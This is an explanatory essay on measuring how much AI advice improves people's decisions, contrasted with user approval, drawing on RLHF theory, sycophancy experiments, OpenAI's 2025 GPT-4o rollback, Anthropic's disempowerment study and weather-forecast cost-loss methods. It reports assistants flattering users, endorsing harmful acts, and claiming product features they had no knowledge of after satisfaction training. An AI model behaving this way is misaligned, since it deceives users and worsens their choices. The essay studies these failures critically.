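# Measuring the Decision Value of AI Advice Instead of User Approval

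## What decision value is and how it differs from user approval

The decision value of advice is how much it improves people's choices. It is the difference between how well things turn out on average when a person decides with the advice and how well they would have turned out without it. The idea applies to any adviser, whether a weather service, an accountant or an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. User approval is what users say or show they like. Good advice often earns approval, but approval doesn't make advice good. Companies that build AI assistants also track approval, which is easier to observe than decision value.

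A baker is deciding whether to sign a one-year lease on a shop. If she signs, she will make $60,000 if the street is busy and lose $40,000 if it is quiet, which she thinks are equally likely. If she doesn't sign, she makes nothing. Without advice she should sign, because her expected payoff is half of $60,000 minus half of $40,000, or $10,000. But she can also ask an adviser who knows the district and is right nine times in ten, whether the street is busy or quiet. If she follows the advice, a busy street brings her $54,000 on average, since she signs nine times in ten, and a quiet street costs her $4,000 on average, since she signs only one time in ten. Her expected payoff is halfway between a $54,000 gain and a $4,000 loss, which is $25,000. The advice is therefore worth $15,000 more than deciding alone, whether she gives it five stars or finds the adviser rude and never goes back.

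Decision value is the expected payoff of a person's choices with the advice, minus the expected payoff without it. The payoff is how good an outcome is for that person, in money or another stated unit. The baseline is what the person would have known and chosen without the advice, which here means signing, with an expected payoff of 10. Decision value uses expected payoffs because this adviser is wrong one time in ten, so a baker who goes broke on a recommended street has only weak evidence that the advice was bad. User approval covers ratings, preferences between answers, trust and return visits, none of which is used to calculate decision value.

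The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong, because people without the advice can usually get information some other way. Suppose the baker could pay 8 for a pedestrian count that settles whether the street is busy. Without the adviser, she would buy it and end up with 30 less 8, or 22. With the adviser, she would skip it and expect 25, because the count would add only 4 to her expected payoff if the advice was to sign, and 6 if it was not to. Her choice of shop is less reliable with the advice (25 against 30, leaving out the price of the count), but she is better off by 3. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) treats this case in general, with a model of a person who hears AI advice, updates her beliefs and then decides how much more information to pay for. In that model, more informative advice can lower the quality of the final decision, because it can change her beliefs enough that she stops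 checking, even though the advice is not precise enough to replace the check. The paper measures quality before subtracting the cost of gathering information. Anyone who reports a decision value has to state whether they subtracted that cost.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers collect approval in a few standard ways. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*,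 2025). They list other possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation and the mood of the user's next message.

Developers can use these signals to grade a finished model, and also to change what a model writes through preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

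The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn choices into scores. It gives each answer a number r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap makes the rater more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. The reward model learns only from those choices, so a consequence that no rater saw cannot affect the score.

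Preference training is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code. The baker's question doesn't fit that last kind of training, because nobody can check on the day she asks whether she should sign.

There are still decent reasons to rely on user approval. It costs almost nothing to collect and arrives within seconds, while the result of a lease takes a year and will probably never reach the developer. Although only about 0.1% of Meta's chatbot messages received a heart, Han and colleagues had a hundred thousand hearts to train on. Their reward model predicted how the rate of hearts would differ across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. They also argue that hired annotators working from guidelines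 may not share ordinary users' priorities. The baker can tell whether the answer addressed her question, whether she understood it, and whether it took account of her savings and her tolerance for risk. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When no choice is at stake, such as when someone wants company or help with a birthday message, decision value doesn't apply and approval may be the better guide.

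### From approval to sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. It can arise unintentionally from the ordinary ways people rate advice, as the lease example shows.

Users rate advice before they see its consequences. The baker clicks thumbs-up on the evening she asks, and learns some months later that the street is quiet. By then her click may already be in a training set.

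She also cannot check the answer when she rates it. If she knew whether the street was busy, she would not have needed to ask. So she rates the answer on how clear and confident it is, how kind its tone is, and how well it fits what she already believes.

Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who cite this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer two explanations. Raters may like the answer that feels more supportive, whatever they personally believe, or they may share the user's mistake and so take the correction for an error. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but a user who clicks thumbs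 up or down is rating an answer to their own question.

Training then strengthens whatever earned good ratings, and it can greatly amplify a slight preference. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to endorse the baker's plan or to correct it, and raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then about 0.41. After training, the assistant endorses the plan 60% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 5, even though the raters' preferences are the same. If raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β at 5 would have cut endorsements to 12%.

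So preference training does not always produce flattery. It can increase or reduce it, depending on which answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to questions that contained a user's mistake. The models scored the agreeing answer higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, a large minority given that the user was wrong each time.

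In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and it does not isolate the effect of the clicks. The episode shows more clearly how user approval can mislead a developer. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays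 a New York Times investigation, reports that this version won its trials because people came back more often.

OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, with a plan to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with the timing, since a baker asked a year later knows how her shop did. But it does not supply the baseline, which is what would have happened without the advice. If an assistant talks her out of opening on a street where she would have made 60, she sees a quiet year with her savings intact and may well be grateful.

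An assistant that praises every plan can also do harm. If the baker would have signed anyway, the praise is worth nothing, because her expected payoff is 10 with or without it. But if the praise persuades her to skip the pedestrian count she would otherwise have paid for, her expected payoff falls from 22 to 10.

### Consistency, accuracy and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness in forecasts, none of which is user approval. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality, which here means accuracy, is the match between the forecast and what then happens. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecast in their decisions.

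Consistency, accuracy and value require different evidence. The forecaster fully controls consistency, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out, but outsiders find it hard to verify. Measuring accuracy requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. That record does not show what users did, so measuring value requires studying them.

An outsider can at least try to measure consistency in a language model. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated what small Llama models believed from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, and compared this with what the same models told shoppers, who could see only the products' prices. Training for immediate user satisfaction raised ratings but weakened the link between what the models believed and what they said. When the model had no information about the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of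 the time before this training and 84.5% after. The models' beliefs had not deteriorated nearly as much, so most of the damage was to consistency, and accuracy fell as a result. These models were small and older than today's assistants, so the figures don't show how often a current one does this.

Decision value also differs from accuracy. The meteorologists of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research give the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. They also describe a computer model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Its forecast scores poorly on most standard measures but could be very valuable to someone writing the public forecast for the whole region. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take as their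 motto Murphy's statement that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing decisions.

The Sahara forecast is useless because everyone knows it already, but advice can also be accurate and new to the person who hears it and still be worth nothing. Suppose the baker has the same adviser, still right nine times in ten, but her lease has a break clause, so a quiet street costs her only 5 before she can leave. Without advice, she signs and expects 27.5. A warning from the adviser lowers her estimate of the chance of a busy street from one half to one in ten, but signing still has an expected payoff of 1.5 (a tenth of 60, less nine tenths of 5), compared with 0 for not signing. She should sign whatever she hears, so the advice has no decision value. If she always follows the advice anyway because the adviser is usually right, her expected payoff falls to 26.75, so advice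 that was worth 15 under the first lease now costs her 0.75.

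## When users approve of advice that does not help them

To test whether people prefer advice that helps them, an experimenter has to measure how much they liked the advice and how well the same people then chose. The cleanest way is to randomly assign people different versions of the advice. A developer can reasonably use ratings to pick between two versions if the better-liked one also leads to better choices, but doing so causes harm if that version leads to worse choices.

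Suppose several hundred bakers face the same decision about a lease. A third of them consult an assistant that praises every plan, and they give it 4.6 stars. Another third consult one that is right nine times in ten, sometimes dislike what they hear, and give it 3.9. The first group averages $10,000 each and the second $25,000, so the less useful assistant got the higher rating. To tell whether the praise did harm, we need to compare the first group with the last third. The bakers in that group decide alone and also average $10,000, so on average the praise neither helped nor hurt.

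Two large experiments from 2026 tested sycophantic advice, but only one included a group that decided alone. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Another 6,560 prompts were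 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among the replies that took a clear side, 47% endorsed the act.

Reddit votes are an unreliable standard for who was right, though the result held when the team used crowdworkers' judgements instead. How such answers affect the people who read them matters more, and the team tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the writer in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows the difference the sycophantic answers made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

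| Participants' ratings | Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | Imagined quarrel, with a "human" or "AI" label | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
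| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received the non-sycophantic answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one.

Neither the wording nor the label significantly changed how far flattery moved participants' judgement. But participants trusted the answer less, and thought it worse, when the label led them to believe it came from an AI. Approval fell while the advice's influence stayed about the same, so a user's scepticism about AI isn't much protection against that influence.

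In these experiments, participants rated one kind of answer higher but were more willing to apologise after receiving the other. Whether the higher-rated kind also had less decision value depends on whether apologising would have been good for the participant. For the imagined quarrels there is a fair case that it would, since most readers had blamed the writer. For the live chats nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The main outcome was also a stated intention, and no one checked whether any friendship recovered.

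The study also had no group that went without advice. Every participant received either approval or disapproval. The team considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore arise because flattery made people less willing to apologise, or because criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues describe only the first possibility when they write that sycophancy reduces willingness.

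### Flattery in economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who decided alone. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty that economists often study. These included dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund, choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and estimating a tax bill. Real money was at stake in 24 of the thirty. After reading a task, each participant said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to choose immediately, to talk first for about three minutes with a standard assistant, or to talk first with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

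The standard assistant, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was measurably sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. In each of the thirty tasks, it agreed with users more than it disagreed, on average, and flattered them more than it criticised them.

If people took this at face value, they should have moved further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by comparing participants who leaned towards a higher number with those who leaned lower. Among people who chose alone, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much choices vary between people) apart. After talking to the standard assistant, those who leaned high chose 0.113 SD lower and those who leaned low chose 0.103 SD higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer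 science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow, although the survey mentioned sycophancy before the question.

People can make more similar choices without making better ones. Two people with different tolerances for risk should divide their savings differently, so advice that makes their choices more alike could leave both worse off. The seven tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence, since they come closest to measuring decision value. On those tasks, the standard assistant raised accuracy modestly, by 0.12 SD. On the other tasks, participants became more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves, but flattery could also produce that confidence.

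With the extra instruction, the assistant's share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and it mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. The two camps barely converged, ending up about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. On a five-point scale, users rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be chance. User approval therefore favored the better assistant, but only slightly. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 changed the usefulness rating more than twice as much as the extra instruction did.

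Participants also had some sense of when to ask. They wanted the assistant more often for tasks with a correct answer, where it had something definite to offer, than for moral ones.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

Much of the disagreement comes from the different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's nearest equivalent compared the more sycophantic assistant with the standard one, and both teams found that more flattery leaves people closer to their starting positions. Conlon and Schwardmann add that a mildly flattering assistant can still be better than no assistant, a question that Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not address.

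The difference in approval is harder to explain. Participants in the conflict experiments preferred the flattering answers, while those in the economic experiment slightly preferred the less flattering assistant. But that assistant still tended to agree with its users, whereas the disapproving replies in the conflict experiments told people they had behaved badly. People may enjoy agreement up to a point and find any more of it useless. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found that point. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models as of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic assistant, and one-sidedness did not increase after 2024. An experiment that varied agreement in several steps, from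 blunt criticism to gushing praise, would directly test whether people enjoy it only up to a point.

The two experiments also differ in what participants could lose. Telling a researcher that you don't plan to apologise has no penalty, while a bad tax estimate cost participants a bonus. People may accept flattery more readily when they lose nothing by it. Still, the bonuses were only a few dollars, and much more is at stake in a decision about a lease or a marriage. Neither experiment followed people in the weeks after the session, but a UK trial of personal advice set out to do so.

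The assistant's knowledge also differs between the two settings. It can calculate a tax bill, and users' choices converged more when it mentioned more facts or a number near the correct answer. In a quarrel it hears only one side, and bringing up the other side is often the most useful thing it can do. The sycophantic replies in the conflict experiments were less likely to do this. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but their moral tasks mostly concerned anonymous strangers and small sums. They accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's identity is involved. This seems the most plausible reason to expect different results from the two settings, although nobody has tested both kinds of decision in the same experiment.

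Finally, users may discount flattery that they expect. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a model in which two people with different prior beliefs consult an assistant that has real information but slants it towards what each already believes. In a simplified example, an assistant privately scores the baker's plan at 5 out of 10 and adds 2 points because she seems keen. If she knows that it usually adds 2, she hears "7" and concludes 5, so the slant does no harm. If a new version of the assistant adds 4, she hears "9", subtracts her usual 2 and concludes 7. In this model, flattery misleads people only when it exceeds what they expected.

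The evidence for discounting is suggestive. More sycophancy than usual weakened the convergence, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. But frequent users may just be better at asking questions. The conflict experiments also provide some evidence against discounting. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

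Praise from an adviser who always praises carries almost no information, so if people do discount it, criticism from the same adviser will stand out. In the conflict experiments, most of the difference between the groups would then come from the disapproving answers making people more willing to apologise, and the flattering answers would have had little effect. Testing this would require a group that received no advice.

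### Ratings from assistants in use

Developers seldom have such experiments when they decide whether to release a model. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, test users had rated the model favorably. The standard automated tests, run before any user saw the model, had also generally produced good results, and each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. A few testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI later said that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy and that it had not explicitly told its hands-on testers to look for it.

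OpenAI believes that user feedback probably made the flattery worse, but feedback also helped expose it. The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and then restored the older version. Within days, the public's reactions had contradicted the approval the update received in a small trial. OpenAI has promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. The episode shows that approval failed as a safeguard, but not how much worse anyone's decisions became, because none of the tests OpenAI describes measured what people did with the advice.

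*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring consequences. It examines conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. A smaller model first filtered out conversations where this was unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, and the team compared its ratings with human ones on a set of test conversations. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases were rare. By Anthropic's count, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for actions that didn't fit the user's values in about one in 6,000. The first kind mostly involved the assistant validating what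 the user already thought. In the second, the assistant typically wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the team applied the same method to more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations did overall.

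Ratings followed a different pattern when the text suggested that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me", and when they seemed to have taken on value judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversations above average, even though some had ended relationships or confronted people because of that belief.

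The data don't quite show that users change their minds once they see the results, because the team compared different conversations and did not follow the same users over time. The team treated an expression of regret as one of the main signs that a harmful action had taken place, so low ratings for these conversations are partly built into the definition. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result would not appear in this group. Users who give a thumbs up or down are also an unusual minority, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question.

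The false beliefs matter more for anyone who hopes to make approval a better measure by asking for it later. A user who never discovers the mistake will give the advice the same good rating a month later, which limits how much a developer can gain by training on hindsight feedback from real users.

Users' clicks favoured disempowering conversations more clearly than Anthropic's own training signal did. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Using standards other than user approval seems to have removed most of the preference for such answers without creating a preference against them.

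### Rain forecasts and satisfied patients

Human advisers also need to please people. People often cite two cases from before AI assistants as warnings, but both are weaker than they first appear.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of forecasts from the American television network's website, covering 42 places, with actual precipitation. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, meaning that it rained about as often as the forecasts implied, but lower ones were not. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Someone who would move a picnic indoors at a 20% chance of rain, but not at 5%, would usually have moved it unnecessarily on those days.

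Forecasters may exaggerate small chances of rain to keep their audience, since people are more annoyed by unexpected rain than by unexpected sunshine. This is a popular explanation, but records of forecasts and rainfall don't show what the audience liked. Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias could also have arisen without anyone trying to please. The network's forecasters changed the description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentage to fit. The exaggerated forecasts were still of some use to anyone who knew about the exaggeration. Rain fell in 18% of all same-day periods but less often after a forecast of 20%, so regular visitors could learn that 20% meant a drier day than usual. An experienced user might learn to discount an assistant's praise in the same way.

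The second case comes from medicine, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Fenton and colleagues reported in 2012 that the most satisfied patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital and to die, and spent more on health care and prescriptions. One reading is that doctors earn good ratings by agreeing to drugs and procedures that patients ask for but don't need. Yet the same patients were less likely to visit an emergency department. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review that summarises these findings, also describes a study by Boulding and colleagues in which patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

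These are all associations. No one randomly assigned patients to more or less agreeable doctors, and satisfied patients differ from dissatisfied ones in many ways. The satisfied patients may have been sicker to begin with and so had more contact with their doctors. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a national survey of 10,157 American adults, only partly supports this explanation. People with higher health spending were more satisfied, but so were people in better physical and mental health, which on its own should have made satisfied patients less likely to die. The link between satisfaction and death is therefore a poor estimate of how pleasing patients affects them, though it is a good reason to run a trial.

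## Pricing errors with the cost-loss method

Ratings don't measure what a mistake costs. Meteorologists use the simple cost-loss method to calculate this for decisions about whether to pay for protection against something that may not happen. They put a price on each kind of error, total the costs for a person who acts on the forecast, and compare that with the total for the same person acting without it. The difference is the forecast's decision value in money. Dividing it by what perfect information would save gives the forecast's relative value.

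Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss method to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström. Allan Murphy developed much of the theory from the 1960s onwards. In the late 1990s, researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), including Tim Palmer, used the method to explain probability forecasts to users who found them hard to understand, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*.

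### From warnings to a bill

Suppose a grower loses $50 worth of greenhouse seedlings on any freezing night unless she runs a heater, which costs $10 a night. The event is a frost, and the protective action is heating. The cost of heating, C, is $10 and the loss it prevents, L, is $50, so her cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 0.2.

On each of 100 evenings, a weather service tells her whether to expect frost that night. The base rate is 0.1, so frost occurs on ten nights. The service has a hit rate of 0.8, so it warns her on eight of those ten. Its false alarm rate is 0.1, so it also warns her on nine of the 90 nights without frost.

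| | Frost | No frost | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No warning | 2 | 81 | 83 |

If she obeys every warning, she heats on 17 nights for $170 and loses $100 to the two frosts the service missed, a total of $270.

That figure means little until we know what she would have paid otherwise. Without warnings, but knowing that one night in ten freezes, she can only choose a fixed policy. Heating every night costs $1,000 and never heating costs $500, so she should never heat, and $500 is her baseline. With perfect information she would heat on just the ten freezing nights and pay $100. Perfect information would therefore save her $400, and the warnings save her $230, so their relative value is 230/400, or 0.575. In general:

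relative value = (expense of best fixed policy − expense with the forecast) / (expense of best fixed policy − expense with perfect information)

If α is the cost-loss ratio, o the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the same formula becomes

V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα].

C and L appear only through their ratio, so a farm with a hundred times as much at stake gets the same relative value.

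The baseline assumes that the grower knows only the base rate, but like the baker, she may have other information. For practical work, *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing a forecast with whatever information people already use.

Her neighbour gets the same warnings and has the same seedlings, but his heater burns $30 of fuel a night. If he follows the warnings, he pays $510 for heating and loses $100 to frosts the forecast missed, a total of $610. Never heating would have cost him $500, and perfect information $300. The forecast's relative value for him is therefore −0.55, which means he would be better off without it, although it saves her money.

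### When to protect

Heating costs C whether or not frost comes, while leaving the heater off costs pL on average, where p is the chance of frost and L is the loss if frost comes. A grower should therefore heat when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L.

Of the 17 nights with a warning, eight froze, so a warning means a 47% chance of frost. That is well above the first grower's cost-loss ratio of 0.2 but below her neighbour's 0.6. He should leave the heater off even when the service warns him, so the warnings are worth nothing to him, and following them would leave him worse off. Two of the 83 nights without a warning froze, a chance of 2.4%, so anyone who could heat for less than about $1.20 a night should do it every night, with or without a warning. These warnings can therefore only help growers whose cost-loss ratios lie between 0.024 and 0.47.

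The rule also works when protection is partial. If the heater saves only $40 of the $50, the grower divides the heater's cost by $40 and heats when the chance of frost is above 0.25.

The cost-loss method can also allow for people who dislike risk. A grower who couldn't afford to replace her seedlings might sensibly heat at a 10% chance of frost, even though her costs imply a threshold of 20%. Richardson replaces money with utility, a number for how good each outcome is to the person. The best outcome, a mild night with the heater off, gets 1, and the worst, an unprotected frost, gets 0. The grower then says what chance of frost would leave her indifferent between heating and taking the risk, and that chance replaces C/L in the formulas. She doesn't have to price any of the outcomes, which helps when the loss is hard to express in money.

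Even when the average loss is low, losses in some months can be very large. Stephenson (2025) studied this in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, using a hazard that occurs one day in thirty, a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, and a warning system with adjustable sensitivity. Over 30 forecasts, a false alarm rate of 0.08 gave the lowest average total loss, but a rate of 0.23 was best for limiting unusually large totals. By the paper's formula, that increase raises the hit rate from about 0.47 to 0.75, so someone who mainly fears a bad month should accept many more false alarms.

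### Who gains most

For anyone whose cost-loss ratio is above the base rate, the formula for relative value simplifies to

V = H − F × [(1 − o)/o] × [α/(1 − α)],

which falls as α rises. Below the base rate it becomes

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − α)/α],

which rises with α. Relative value therefore peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and there both formulas give H − F. In the frost example the peak is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and it belongs to a grower whose heater costs $5 a night. Without a forecast she has no good way to choose, since heating every night and never heating would both cost her $500.

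Actual forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson plotted the relative value of ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics during the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect information from a single yes-or-no forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it.

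*Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the scores forecast-testing software, uses measured costs from Thornes's study of a stretch of British motorway in the winter of 1995–96. Gritting the road cost £20,000 a night, and a frost on an ungritted road cost £160,000. Over 77 nights the forecast caught 29 frosts, missed four and gave six false alarms, so it was right 87% of the time. Gritting every night would have cost £1.54 million, following the forecast cost £1.34 million, and perfect foresight would have cost £660,000. The forecast's relative value was therefore only 0.227. The four missed frosts accounted for nearly half the cost of following the forecast, and gritting every night would have avoided those losses.

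According to the tutorial, almost no real cost-loss figures exist, partly because they are commercially or politically sensitive and partly because nobody knows the full costs, such as the damage that salt does to vehicles. The model also assigns the same loss to every frost, although a hard frost during a power cut does more harm than a mild one. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for losses that compound, and find that conclusions about a forecast's value depend heavily on this penalty and on the assumed cost of protection.

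### Why probabilities serve more people than warnings

A service that issues yes-or-no warnings has to decide how likely a frost must be before it warns anyone. Any threshold it picks will be wrong for some growers. If it publishes the probability instead, each grower can apply her own threshold.

Suppose the frost service had based its warnings on calibrated probabilities. On five of the 17 nights with a warning, it put the chance of frost at 80%, and four froze. On the other twelve, it put the chance at one in three, and four froze. Among the nights without a warning, it put the chance at 5% on 40 nights, two of which froze, and at zero on 43, none of which froze. The table compares growers who obey the warnings with growers who see the probabilities and heat whenever the chance of frost exceeds their own cost-loss ratio. Relative value is in brackets.

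| Heating cost per night | Cost-loss ratio | Best fixed policy | Perfect information | Obeying warnings | Using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.02 | $100 | $10 | $117 (−0.19) | $57 (0.48) |
| $5 | 0.1 | $500 | $50 | $185 (0.70) | $185 (0.70) |
| $10 | 0.2 | $500 | $100 | $270 (0.575) | $270 (0.575) |
| $20 | 0.4 | $500 | $200 | $440 (0.20) | $400 (0.33) |
| $30 | 0.6 | $500 | $300 | $610 (−0.55) | $450 (0.25) |

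The service has no new information, but nobody loses by switching to probabilities, and the growers whom the warnings harmed now gain. A broadcaster can't issue a different warning to each listener, but an AI assistant could ask a grower what heating costs and how much she would lose in a frost, then give her a yes or no suited to her answers.

Weather centres usually get their probabilities from an ensemble, running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counting how often the event occurs. Palmer and Richardson found that ECMWF's ensemble had more value than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio for summer rain over Europe in 2014. An ensemble isn't always better at every ratio. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble's relative value for strong winds one day ahead peaked at 0.34, against 0.23 for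 a single forecast, but the single forecast had some value for ratios up to 0.28 and the ensemble only up to 0.25.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. The scores tutorial illustrates this with invented probabilities for the motorway nights. The forecast chance of frost is 10% on 13 of the nights, but three of those 13 (23%) freeze. A crew with a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 that trusted the 10% would not grit on those nights, and the forecasts would have a relative value of 0.227, the same as the original warnings. Gritting on those nights too would raise the value to 0.477. A crew with good records can discover the error and adjust for it, or the forecaster can correct the probabilities before publishing them.

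Analysts often publish figures as if someone had already made that correction. They try every threshold on past data and report the best result for each cost-loss ratio. Laugesen and colleagues point out that this overstates the value users will get, because users have to choose a threshold before the event. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, states that it reports potential value after ideal recalibration.

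### When people stop listening

In the frost example, nine of the 17 warnings were false, although the false alarm rate was only 0.1. Because the grower sees more than half of the warnings fail, she may stop following them, even though following them saves her money.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same method to the fable. Responding to an alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought there was at least a 10% chance of one, even if most of his alarms then proved false. In the fable, however, the villagers stopped coming because of his false alarms.

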